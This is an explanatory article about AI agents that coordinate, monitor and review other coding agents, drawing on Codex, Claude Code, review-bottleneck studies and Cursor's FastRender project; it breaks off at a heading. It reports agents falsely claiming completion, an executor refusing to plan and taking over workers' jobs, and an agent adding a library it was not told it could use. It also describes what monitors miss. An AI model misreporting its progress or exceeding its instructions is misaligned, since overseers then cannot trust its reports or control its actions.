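# AI agents that coordinate and supervise other AI agents in software development

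## What coordinating and supervising agents are

In software development, coordinating and supervising agents are AI systems that manage other AI systems. A coordinating agent breaks a goal into tasks, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. A supervising agent checks other agents' work, either while they work or after they finish. The agents they manage, called workers, write functions, fix bugs and run tests. All of these agents are language models, sometimes the same model with different instructions, so a model now makes decisions that a lead developer or code reviewer used to make. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March that coding tools widely supported the basic pattern, in which one agent starts others and collects their results.

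### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or run a program. It becomes an agent when ordinary software gives it tools (actions the model can request in a set format, such as reading a file or running a command) and runs it in a loop. *Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into turns. In each turn, the software calls the model, extracts an action from its reply, executes it and adds the result to the text the model receives next. An agent fixing a faulty date calculation might search for the function, read it, change a line, run the tests, get an error and change the line again. The loop continues until the model stops requesting actions or reaches a limit. The record of all the messages, tool calls and results is called the trace.

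The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Everything an agent has read takes up room in it, including long error logs and files that turned out to be irrelevant. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the concepts behind its coding agent Codex, describes how useful information gets buried under noisy intermediate output and how performance drops as less relevant detail fills the conversation. OpenAI recommends keeping the main agent on requirements and decisions and giving the noisy searching to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts for a bounded job. The subagents return summaries to the main agent.

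The drawback is that a new agent starts with an almost empty context window. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature of the company's coding tool, a new team member loads the project's standing instructions and a brief from the lead agent, but none of the lead's conversation. If the lead learned earlier that a module breaks under load but left that out of the brief, the worker won't have that information. Information can also be lost in the other direction if an agent omits it from its handoff, the written report it leaves when it finishes or when another agent takes its place.

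The harness is the ordinary software around the models that starts agents, passes messages, stores state and enforces limits. In OpenAI's programming interface for agents, the harness supplies the tools a main agent uses to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a larger system, with limits of 16 agents at once by default and 1,000 in a run to prevent runaway loops. Its harness also saves each finished agent's result so that an interrupted run can resume. If an agent's output stops for long enough, the harness restarts that agent from the same prompt, up to five times. The new attempt doesn't have the old one's transcript, but any files the old one changed stay changed. An agent that steadily produces wrong code never triggers the timer, which only measures time without output.

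### The path of a code change

A repository holds a project's files and their history. To change something, a developer usually opens a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main version, and saves the changes there in steps called commits. When the branch is ready, the developer pushes it to a shared server and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the shared code. Continuous integration then automatically builds the project and runs its tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected. Another developer traditionally reviews the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and comments on it, approves it or asks for changes. The merge joins the branch to the main version. Many projects set rules on the server that block a merge until certain checks have passed.

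Agents' work takes the same path, but several agents working in one folder can overwrite each other's edits. Git, the most common software for managing repositories, can prevent this with worktrees, which are separate checkouts of one repository, each with its own copy of the files. Anthropic recommends worktrees for parallel work on the same files. Its agent teams do not use them, so whoever divides the work has to give each agent a different set of files.

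### What each role receives, produces and may do

| Role | Receives | Produces | May do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | One task and a written brief | Code, test results or findings, and a handoff | Edit files and run commands within set limits |
| Coordinating agent | A goal from a person, later the workers' reports | A task list, briefs, a combined result | Start, redirect and replace workers; in some systems merge their work |
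| Monitoring agent | Messages and actions from a run in progress | A warning or a verdict, with reasons | Block an action; in some systems stop or restart the run |
| Reviewing agent | A finished change and the code around it | Comments, a score or a verdict | Advise; in some systems block the change or rewrite it |

A coordinating agent that only plans is usually called a planner, as in the project where the company Cursor had agents write a web browser. The powers in the last column come from the harness and the user's settings, and vary considerably between products.

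A worker normally works under the restrictions of the session that started it. In Codex, workers inherit that session's sandbox, the boundary within which an agent may act without asking. In Claude Code, a worker's request for permission appears in the lead's session, where the user answers it. Workers in Claude Code can message each other, but Anthropic does not let one agent consent on the user's behalf, or let an agent that has been refused pass the action to a teammate to get around the refusal. If the lead tells a worker to shut down, the worker may decline and explain why.

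OpenAI's *Auto-review* is a well-documented monitoring agent. OpenAI calls it a reviewer, but it acts while the run is under way. The main Codex agent works inside a sandbox and must request approval to act outside it, for example to contact a blocked network address. The harness sends the request to a second agent instead of pausing for a person. The second agent sees the exact action and a compact transcript with the user's messages and the relevant tool calls and outputs, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It approves or denies the request and gives its reasons. After a denial, the main agent is instructed either to find a materially safer way, without working around the denial to reach the same outcome, or to stop and ask the user. Stopping to ask the user is an escalation, in which an agent hands a decision to a person. Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row or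 ten within the last fifty reviews.

A model judges each case, and a simple count determines when the whole process has gone on too long. The second agent evaluates only requests to cross the boundary, a major limitation that OpenAI acknowledges. For example, it would not check a wrong tax calculation that a worker writes in its own folder.

The reviewing agent's job is to find that mistake. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service that runs when someone opens a pull request, on every push, or on request. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks the candidate problems against how the code behaves to remove false alarms. The remaining problems appear as comments on the affected lines, each with a severity: a bug to fix before merging, a minor issue, or a bug that existed before the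 change. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

Anthropic's Code Review service cannot block a merge by itself. Its check always ends with a neutral result, even when the review crashes or runs out of time, so the server's merge rules ignore it. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that approval stays with a human. But the check's output includes a machine-readable count of findings by severity, and a customer can write a short continuous integration script that reads the count and refuses the merge. The reviewing agent then blocks merges instead of only advising, and a false alarm that would have wasted a few minutes of someone's attention holds up sound work.

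Some reviewing agents may rewrite the code instead of only commenting on it. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model revised another's solutions to programming problems. When the weaker of the two models was the reviewer, it broke more working solutions than it repaired faulty ones. A reviewer that rewrites code becomes a second author, and its changes go unreviewed unless somebody adds another check.

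### Coordination without supervision

A coordinating agent decides which agents do what and in which order, while a supervising agent judges whether their work is sound. The two roles are easy to confuse because one agent often does both. For example, a lead agent that reads a worker's report and accepts it has made a supervisory judgement, even if nobody configured it as a supervisor. Other designs split the roles, as in an Anthropic system with separate agents for planning, generating and evaluating.

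Claude Code's agent teams show that a lead agent can coordinate workers without supervising their plans. A user can have a worker write a plan before it changes any files. The worker sends the plan to the lead for approval, and Claude Code approves it as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The worker's later edits and commands still go through the ordinary permission checks, but a user who assumes that approval means the plan was reviewed would be mistaken. By contrast, *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026), the write-up of a March conference talk, describes a demonstration in which the lead noticed that a plan lacked a necessary database change and sent it back. Either the feature has changed since or the demonstration depended on Osmani's set-up.

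Anthropic also reports that workers sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which blocks every task that depends on it. It says the lead sometimes declares the team finished while tasks remain open, or starts doing the work itself instead of waiting for its workers.

Users can automate part of the supervision with hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set moments. For example, when an agent tries to mark a task as done, a hook can run the tests and, if they fail, block the change and send the errors back to the agent. Osmani recommends such hooks, along with a permanent reviewing agent for every three or four workers that has read-only access and starts automatically each time a worker completes a task.

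### From fixed pipelines to agent teams

ChatDev and MetaGPT, two research systems from 2023 and 2024, imitated the division of labour in a software company. Their designers fixed the order of the roles in advance, and each role completed one phase and handed the work to the next role. Cho and colleagues contrast such pipelines with a later design in which a central coordinating agent picks the next agent at each step, as in the research systems HyperAgent (2024) and BOAD (2026). The later design suits debugging better because agents may have to go back to reading code after a failed test, and nobody can know in advance how often that will happen.

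Agents in BOAD and HyperAgent keep no record of earlier searches from one call to the next, so they needlessly reread the same files and repeat the same passages in their answers. With one small open model, Cho and colleagues measured 10.3 kilojoules of processor energy per task for a single agent, 17.5 for BOAD and 25.6 for HyperAgent.

Commercial tools took up the coordinating agent and, in 2026, surrounded it with features for whole teams. Claude Code currently has several arrangements, which Anthropic sorts by who coordinates:

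- With subagents, the main agent delegates and collects results inside one conversation.
- In agent view, a person hands out independent tasks and comes back later to look at them.
- In an agent team, a lead supervises long-running workers that share a task list and exchange messages. A worker can claim the next free task by itself, and a task that depends on another stays locked until the other is complete. Anthropic suggests three to five workers. The feature is experimental and off by default.
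- In a dynamic workflow, a script determines what runs next, and dozens or hundreds of agents can take part.

Workflows resemble the early pipelines, which ran in a fixed order, except that the model writes a new script to set the order for each task. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this as Claude writing its own harness. A person can read the script before it runs and run it again later, which isn't possible with decisions a lead agent makes turn by turn. The script also keeps intermediate results out of the main agent's context window, which receives only the final answer.

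According to OpenAI's configuration manual, *Subagents*, Codex comes with a general agent, a worker for implementation and an explorer for reading code. Users can define others, each with its own model, instructions and permissions. One of OpenAI's examples uses three agents to review a pull request, none of which may edit anything. By default, Codex keeps at most six agents open at once and does not let subagents start other subagents.

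In May 2026, Codex still started subagents only when the user asked. By September, OpenAI offered eligible accounts a setting called Ultra, in which ChatGPT delegates suitable work without being asked. At the other levels, the user still has to ask. Claude Code has also moved in this direction. Once a user turns on agent teams, it can form a team without being asked. The model then partly determines how many agents run, and so how much work needs checking.

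The best overview of the other large products is Osmani's, but it dates from March, and such tools change within months. GitHub's Copilot coding agent took a written issue, worked on it in GitHub's own environment, reviewed its own changes and opened a draft pull request. Cursor ran agents on isolated machines in the cloud. Google's Jules did the same, but it first drew up a plan and wrote no code until a person had approved it.

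## Why checking moves to AI when there is too much code to read

The usual argument for having agents check other agents' code is that agents multiply the amount of code a team produces, while the number of people who can review it and the speed at which they read grow slowly. Code that nobody has read is risky to run, so the argument concludes that machines must do much of the checking. The premises hold up fairly well, though the best-known figures overstate them. The conclusion needs more support, because a team could instead produce less code, and because needing an automatic reviewer doesn't make one reliable.

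### How much more code there is

The companies that build coding agents report the highest shares of AI-written code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Other reported shares are much lower. Fortune (2026) cites Microsoft's chief executive, who put the figure at about 30% in April 2025. It also cites a paper in *Science*, which found that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by American programmers on GitHub. Both figures are old for this field, and the gap may have narrowed since.

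How much code there is to review depends on the total written, whatever share of it AI writes, and that total has grown. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. That matters less for measuring reviewers' workload, because they have to read the lines regardless of quality.

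Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year and lines per change by 106%. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a steeper rise on GitHub, from about one billion commits in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026, or about fourteen times the 2025 weekly average. But commits are a poor measure of how much code there is to read, since an agent may save its work far more often than a person would.

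Broader data show smaller increases. Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests with AI, but no statistically significant increase in finished software, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Their November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms (Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). Some of the extra code also doesn't reach the main branch, the shared version of the code. CircleCI, which sells continuous integration, analyzed 28 million automatic build and test runs, as cited by the technology publisher O'Reilly. The number of runs rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch fell by 7%.

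So agents increase output by anything from a quarter to several times over, depending on the company and the measure. The case for automated checking is stronger where the increase is larger.

### How much people can read

People cannot check every commit when a group of agents produces 1,000 an hour, roughly the peak rate that Cursor reported for its browser project. If each commit takes ten minutes to check, an hour's output takes 10,000 minutes, which would keep about 167 people reading without a break. The software researcher Monperrus writes in *The End of Code Review* that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. Even at 15%, it would take about 1,100 developers to do the work of those 167 readers.

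Few companies run agents at that rate, but moderate growth can also cause long delays. In Chen and Stratton's data, the number of pull requests rose by 23% and the proportion of employees doing reviews by 14%, while the average time to review and merge a change rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Waiting times in any queue rise steeply when work arrives about as fast as people can process it. Each pull request also drew 35% more comments, so reviewers had more changes to review and more work to do on each one. Developers don't want to fill the gap themselves, either. In earlier research that Houck cites, they said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review.

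### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) describes how one company handled this pressure. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers had the company's tool logs and its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

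Early adopters already opened far more pull requests before they had the AI tools, so simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The study instead used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which measures how each developer's output changes after they start using AI and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 24 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The colleagues' increase could reflect the new target or anything else that affected everyone, so the estimated effect of AI is only the increase from 22 to 24, about 9%. The design is staggered because developers started in different months, which helps separate the effect of starting from the effects of other events on particular dates.

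In the main version, the model for a developer's output in a given month was:

log(*y*) = *a* + *m* + *b* × *A* + *c* × log(1 + *U*)

Here *y* is the number of pull requests, *a* is the developer's usual level, and *m* covers everything that affected all developers that month. *A* is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise. *U* is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the month before. He and his colleagues estimated *b* at 0.11, an immediate jump of about 12%, and *c* at 0.025. At the level of use in April 2026, the two terms together add 0.38, or 1.46 times as many pull requests. The *c* term is only an association, since developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written lines.

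The estimate assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat before they started using AI, which supports this assumption, but the tools were not assigned at random. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted AI, give average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

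The company did reach its target. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the company changed how it reviewed:

| Share of all pull requests with | Before | After |
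|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The last figures for human and AI review add up to more than 100%, so at least half of the pull requests got both. People did more reviewing even though the percentages fell. They commented on more changes than before, because volume tripled and 21% of the later total is about two thirds more pull requests than 39% of the earlier one. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold by the same rough arithmetic, and the typical reviewer's approvals without comment doubled.

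The difference-in-differences design covers output but not these review figures, which describe one company over time, with no similar company for comparison. The company's managers also made their own decisions during the study. Late in the study, for example, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Overall delays then fell because fewer changes went through careful human review, but changes that received a written human review still took longer than before the surge.

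Reading all the code at the company He and colleagues studied would have taken a lot of time, but it looks possible, unlike at 1,000 commits an hour. *The code review is dead... long live the code review*, from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, uses the example of an engineer who needs thirty minutes to review 500 lines. The average developer in He and colleagues' data changed about 5,200 lines a month before the target and 12,500 in April 2026, after they capped the largest changes. At Thoughtworks' pace, reading one developer's output would have gone from about five hours a month to twelve and a half. That is about 8% of a 160-hour working month, within the time that Monperrus says developers already spend on review. This is a rough estimate, because Thoughtworks chose its pace for illustration and a real reviewer also has to read surrounding code and revised versions.

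### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence

If fewer people read the code, more defects should get through. He and colleagues looked for this in reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and a developer's own share did not rise after they adopted AI. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can't support much more than that.

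A team reverts a change only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is easier than fixing it. A billing error that affects a few customers may go unnoticed for months, and much of the AI-written code in the study was only a few months old when the data ended. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times at the level of AI use in April 2026, but the share of pull requests reverted fell because all pull requests rose by 1.8 times.

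Developers can also fix a defect in a new pull request and leave the faulty one in place. Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but without access to the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers opened more fixes, by 5.3 percentage points, but also more new features, by 4.8 points, which suggests that they were simply busier.

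Some vendors report much worse results. In a sample of 470 pull requests, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, found 10.83 issues per AI-authored pull request and 6.45 per human-only one, though it could not guarantee that the human-only group contained no AI-written code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 243% and merges without any review rose by 31%. Osmani notes that both companies sell products in this market. The Faros data also don't show that missing reviews caused the incidents, since worse code or larger changes could also have caused them.

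The risk also depends on the code, since a defect can do much more harm in a payment system than in a prototype with no users. Leaving important code unread is risky, but having a person read it removes only part of the risk, because human review was never a dependable safeguard against the deeper defects. Monperrus cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that reviewers mostly do not find them.

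### How far other organisations have gone

Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter on the software industry, that around January 2026 engineering directors began talking about review as the new bottleneck. He also describes a boom in AI review tools. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...* that LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. About 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

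CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review and benefits from the message that human reviewers can't keep up. But 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging, so AI review at these organisations is mostly an addition to human review, at least officially. The human review is often shallow. When reviewing such code, 58% understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

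Human review of agents' pull requests has become more common in public projects on GitHub. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for people's own pull requests. These figures may overstate the improvement, because in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Depending on how that developer is counted, agents' work receives either more or less independent review than people's work. In either case, these projects did not give up human review despite their heavy use of agents, contrary to what the argument from volume would predict.

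### Monperrus's case for replacing human review

Monperrus goes further than most in arguing that agents can already serve every goal of code review at lower cost, and that mandatory human review of routine changes is no longer worth it. An agent can read the whole file, the tests and the history of each function, while a person usually reads only the diff. It can fix a defect and rerun the tests without waiting for the author. It can also spread knowledge by writing explanations and updating documentation whenever a change is merged, which Monperrus considers more reliable than comments from a busy colleague.

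He thinks the common arrangement, in which agents write code and people must approve it, is a dead end. Reviewers become the bottleneck, and under pressure they approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, so their approval only makes the code seem safe. He would have independent agents review routine changes and people review high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, where a named person must answer for the result.

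The growth in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company fits this prediction. But when people there did review AI-written changes, they wrote about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to finish than with comparable changes. Some reviewers evidently stopped reading closely while others put in more effort, so it is an overstatement to call human review of agents' code an empty formality.

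The claim about cost also depends on the product. Anthropic's Code Review service charges $15 to $25 per review, as much as ten minutes of work by a reviewer who costs $90 to $150 an hour, so it saves little or no money on a small change. Its advantage is capacity. A company can buy a thousand reviews in an hour but cannot hire the 167 people it would need to do them in that time. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's take 20 minutes, and language models can give different answers to the same request.

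His evidence is weakest on whether agents review as well as people. He relies heavily on their success at fixing reported bugs, which is a different skill because someone has already found and described the bug, while a reviewer has to find out whether there is one. He lists how many defects agents detect compared with human reviewers as an open research question, and acknowledges that claims either way rest on indirect evidence until someone measures this. He also promises to show that agents can build a team's shared awareness of its code, but gives no separate argument for it.

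### What people learn from reviewing

The programmers in Agarwal and colleagues' research often defend human review for reasons other than finding bugs. Attentive reviewers learn how a change works, so more than one person can maintain it later. One programmer wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." The researchers collected blog posts and Reddit discussions, used language models to label the opinions in a sample of 3,100, and built a theory of how the influences on review affect each other. In this theory, when a team reads less, its members understand less of their own code and become worse at reviewing the next change, which makes them more likely to skim it. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory for others to test. Their material consists of opinions, and some of it comes from vendors or may be AI-written.

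Monperrus concedes part of the point and recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that would disappear. Thoughtworks similarly suggests that a senior and a junior developer work together with an agent, and that teams periodically read through agents' code together just to understand it. These practices can spread knowledge without a person approving every merge, but they take up some of the hours that automated review was supposed to free. Monperrus leaves that time out of his comparison.

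Responsibility is harder to replace, because a company can put a name on every change but the named person may be unable to explain code they have never read. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Even in this simple case, no answer got a majority. About 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. Unclear ownership may also cause delays. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish report on data from the analytics company LinearB, describes agents' pull requests waiting more than five times as long for review as others. One problem it identifies is that an agent's change may have no clear owner to see it through.

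Osmani accepts that people will not go back to reading every line, but he wants them to remain accountable and to decide whether a change was worth making. He points out that a reviewing model examines the code that exists and rarely identifies a requirement that nobody wrote down. A person who knows what customers need might notice it, but only if they look at the change.

### Producing less code

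Teams decide how much code to accept, but the argument that there is too much to read treats the amount as fixed. Osmani advises teams to refuse changes without a stated purpose and test results, and to instruct agents to keep changes small. The Linux Foundation has made a similar demand for open-source projects, where volunteers receive submissions from strangers. According to TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time*, the foundation's researchers found that a quarter of pull requests are described as low-quality "AI slop". Its head of research wants contributors to take responsibility for testing their code and disclosing their use of AI, which would shift some of the checking back to them.

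How much a team would lose by limiting its output depends on what the extra code is worth. Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in finished software, which suggests that the team may lose little. Osmani also cites the analytics company GitClear, which found that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users but had gained only about 12% in productivity over a year. He treats the gap between the two numbers as the size of the review problem. But GitClear got the first number by comparing users with non-users and the second by comparing users with their own earlier output, so the gap does not reliably measure waste.

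He and colleagues' results suggest that most of the extra code is not padding. Pull requests for new features roughly doubled at their company, and developers did not inflate their numbers by splitting work into smaller pieces. However, the researchers could not measure what the added code accomplished. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. A company weighing whether to slow its agents down should count the money it would save as well as the reviewers' time. If it finds the extra features worth having, limiting output can reduce the need for automated checking but won't remove it.

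### Needing automated review does not make it reliable

The volume of code can make automated checking necessary, but it doesn't show that the checking works. At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests, but that figure measures how often the tool ran, not how many defects it found or missed.

Most organisations are poorly placed to test Monperrus's claim on their own code. In LeadDev's survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. That practice catches false alarms, but not defects that the tool fails to flag. Those show up later in production, and only 22% of respondents said that their organisations track production defects. Monperrus proposes the share of defects that reach production despite an agent's approval as a basic measure of AI review, but most of these organisations lack the data to calculate it.

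In one such published test, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes to its own code and found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. This is a real benefit, since the company's engineers had missed those bugs. But the reviewer would have missed the rest, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms it would have raised.

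## How a coordinating agent divides and combines work

Some defects enter a project before any reviewing agent sees the code, because a coordinating agent divided the work badly or combined pieces that don't fit together. Cursor has described this in unusual detail. Its engineer Wilson Lin had groups of agents build a web browser called FastRender, and he reorganised them several times during the project.

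### The cycle from goal to merge

A coordinating agent first reads the goal and enough of the repository to see what already exists, then writes tasks. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a method in which each task should take one to four hours, produce one deliverable and need no contact with other workers. The written task gives instructions, the files the worker may change, the tasks that must finish first and the conditions the result must meet. It also includes best-case, expected and worst-case time estimates.

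The wording of the instructions a planner receives affects how it divides a goal. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that planners told to create many tasks created only a few, while those told to create 20 to 100 made much more ambitious plans. He also found that banning partial implementations worked better than a reminder to finish implementations. These are observations from running the system, and he gives no measurements for them.

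Next, the coordinating agent puts the tasks in order. For example, a task that displays a database column has to wait for the task that adds it. The harness then starts a worker for each task that is ready. SPOQ gives each new worker its task, the relevant part of the overall plan and the output of the tasks it depends on. On a second attempt, the worker also gets the reviewer's comments, which SPOQ limits to 20 lines to save room in the coordinating agent's context window.

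In Cursor's system, a worker that finishes its task leaves a handoff covering what it did, where it deviated from the task, any concerns and what it found out. The last three let the coordinating agent change its plan. For example, a worker adding discount codes to an online shop might find that two separate functions calculate the total price. If the worker reports this as well as the finished feature, the coordinating agent can have the two functions combined before other workers build on either.

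SPOQ also asks each worker for a confidence score between 0 and 1, which, like the rest of the handoff, is the worker's own assessment. A worker that misunderstood its task can report a wrong result with high confidence, and the coordinating agent has no reason to doubt the report unless it or another agent checks the code.

Finally, the coordinating agent, the worker or a separate agent must merge the changes. Cursor tried more than one of these options. The coordinating agent then reads the updated code, compares it with the goal and plans again.

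### Why equal agents failed at Cursor

FastRender started in November 2025 as Lin's side project with a single agent. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of its plan, often stopped to announce success and got stuck on complicated details. Lin then had it draw up a graph of tasks and manually started agents to do them. These agents produced more code, but the results were hardly better, because the agents couldn't communicate or comment on the project as a whole.

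His next design had no coordinating agent. All agents had the same role and used one shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and record their progress. A lock on the file, which only one agent could hold at a time, was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 that agents held the lock too long or never released it. Some tried to take the lock when they already held it, and others changed the file without taking the lock.

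Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three. A lock can cause this because only one agent can hold it at a time. If each task takes ten minutes and the agent holds the lock for five of them, one agent finishes six tasks an hour. Any number of agents sharing the lock can finish at most twelve, so twenty agents do the work of two.

Lin replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Agents could read the file at any time, but if it had changed since an agent last read it, the harness rejected that agent's write, and the agent had to read the file again and retry. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents remained confused about who was doing what. As with the lock, no agent was responsible for the hard parts. Agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project went for long periods without real progress.

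Lin's result doesn't rule out working without a coordinating agent, since Anthropic's C compiler project also used none. He also switched from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 during the research and kept rewriting the instructions, so his work was not a controlled comparison of team structures.

### From one executor to a tree of planners

The next design separated the roles. A planner laid out the approach and the deliverables, and an executor was responsible for carrying out the whole plan and assigned tasks to workers. When the executor finished, an independent judge agent decided whether the executor had reached the goal or should run another round.

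This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted as long as its slowest worker. And because the planner had done all its planning at the start, agents that went in the wrong direction kept going until the next round.

To make the system more flexible, Lin removed the planner and let one executor plan and assign work continuously. He also removed the judge. To limit drift, he had the executor regularly rewrite its notes instead of adding to them, had agents summarise their context when it filled up, and encouraged them in their instructions to question their assumptions.

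The continuous executor then began to pause at random, stop running agents and do the work itself. It refused to plan and created only a few narrow tasks. It also failed to merge workers' changes properly and reported that it was finished when it wasn't. The lead agents in Anthropic's agent teams also sometimes take over the work or stop too early.

Lin blames the number of jobs the executor had. It was supposed to plan, explore the code, do research, create tasks, check on workers, review code, edit it, merge results and decide when to stop. His explanation is plausible, but he didn't test it by taking the jobs away one at a time.

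In the design that built most of the browser, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. When part of the goal is large enough, the planner gives it to a subplanner, which can start subplanners of its own. Workers take single tasks and edit their own copies of the repository. They don't know about the larger system and don't talk to other workers. Each worker sends its handoff to the planner that requested the task, so information moves up the tree without every agent following everything.

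*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) describes a demonstration in which one such tree worked on the browser's page styling. The tree had 111 tasks in progress and nine planners, including one for matching style rules to page elements and one for custom properties. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once across several machines, with roughly 300 on each. Nobody could steer a run after it started, so Lin could only stop it, change the instructions and start again.

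That made errors in the original instructions serious. Agents told to implement the web's technical specifications worked at length on obscure features that few websites use. The architecture of the first, simpler version of the browser couldn't be extended to a full browser, and Lin blames his own specification for this. He had also told the agents to build from scratch without saying which outside libraries they could use. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine because it needed a working one and other agents hadn't finished the browser's own. A later run had an explicit list of forbidden libraries.

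### Why the judge and the integrator went

Lin says he removed the judge because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion, and the system was simpler without it. But the executor tended to claim completion too early, which is the kind of error a judge is meant to catch. The tree of planners only partly addresses this. A planner that considers its work done still receives handoffs and can start planning again, but no independent agent checks its decision. Lin's accounts also differ on when he removed the judge. In January he still described a judge working alongside planners and subplanners, but in the later account he says he removed it before that design.

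The integrator was an agent that checked the quality of all incoming work and merged it, so that hundreds of workers wouldn't try to merge at the same time. It became a bottleneck. An integrator that spent one minute on each change could merge only 60 an hour, while the system eventually peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin tried changing the integrator's instructions, then removed it and had workers merge their own changes.

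In January, Lin justified removing the integrator by saying that workers could already handle conflicts. He now writes, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, that workers are bad at resolving conflicts and tend either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. Removing the integrator made merging faster, but it left no agent checking the work with a view of the whole project.

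The project's average commit rate was far below its peak. Willison counted nearly 30,000 commits in the whole project, and even if all of them were made during the week-long run, the average would be about 180 an hour. In the interview, Lin said the peak was thousands of commits an hour, apparently from memory.

To reach this speed, Cursor also accepted that some commits would be broken. At first, Cursor required every commit to be completely correct, so a single typo or changed function could halt the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix the same error, and many got in each other's way. At 1,000 commits an hour, a new commit arrives every 3.6 seconds on average, which is far too little time to build and test a large project.

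Lin therefore allowed small errors, assuming that another agent would soon fix them. He describes the error rate as small and constant but gives no number. He suggests that teams using this approach regularly copy the code to a separate branch and have an agent repair what is broken before a release. Without that step, the shared code may never work, because new errors keep appearing even though agents fix each one quickly.

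### What outsiders found in the browser

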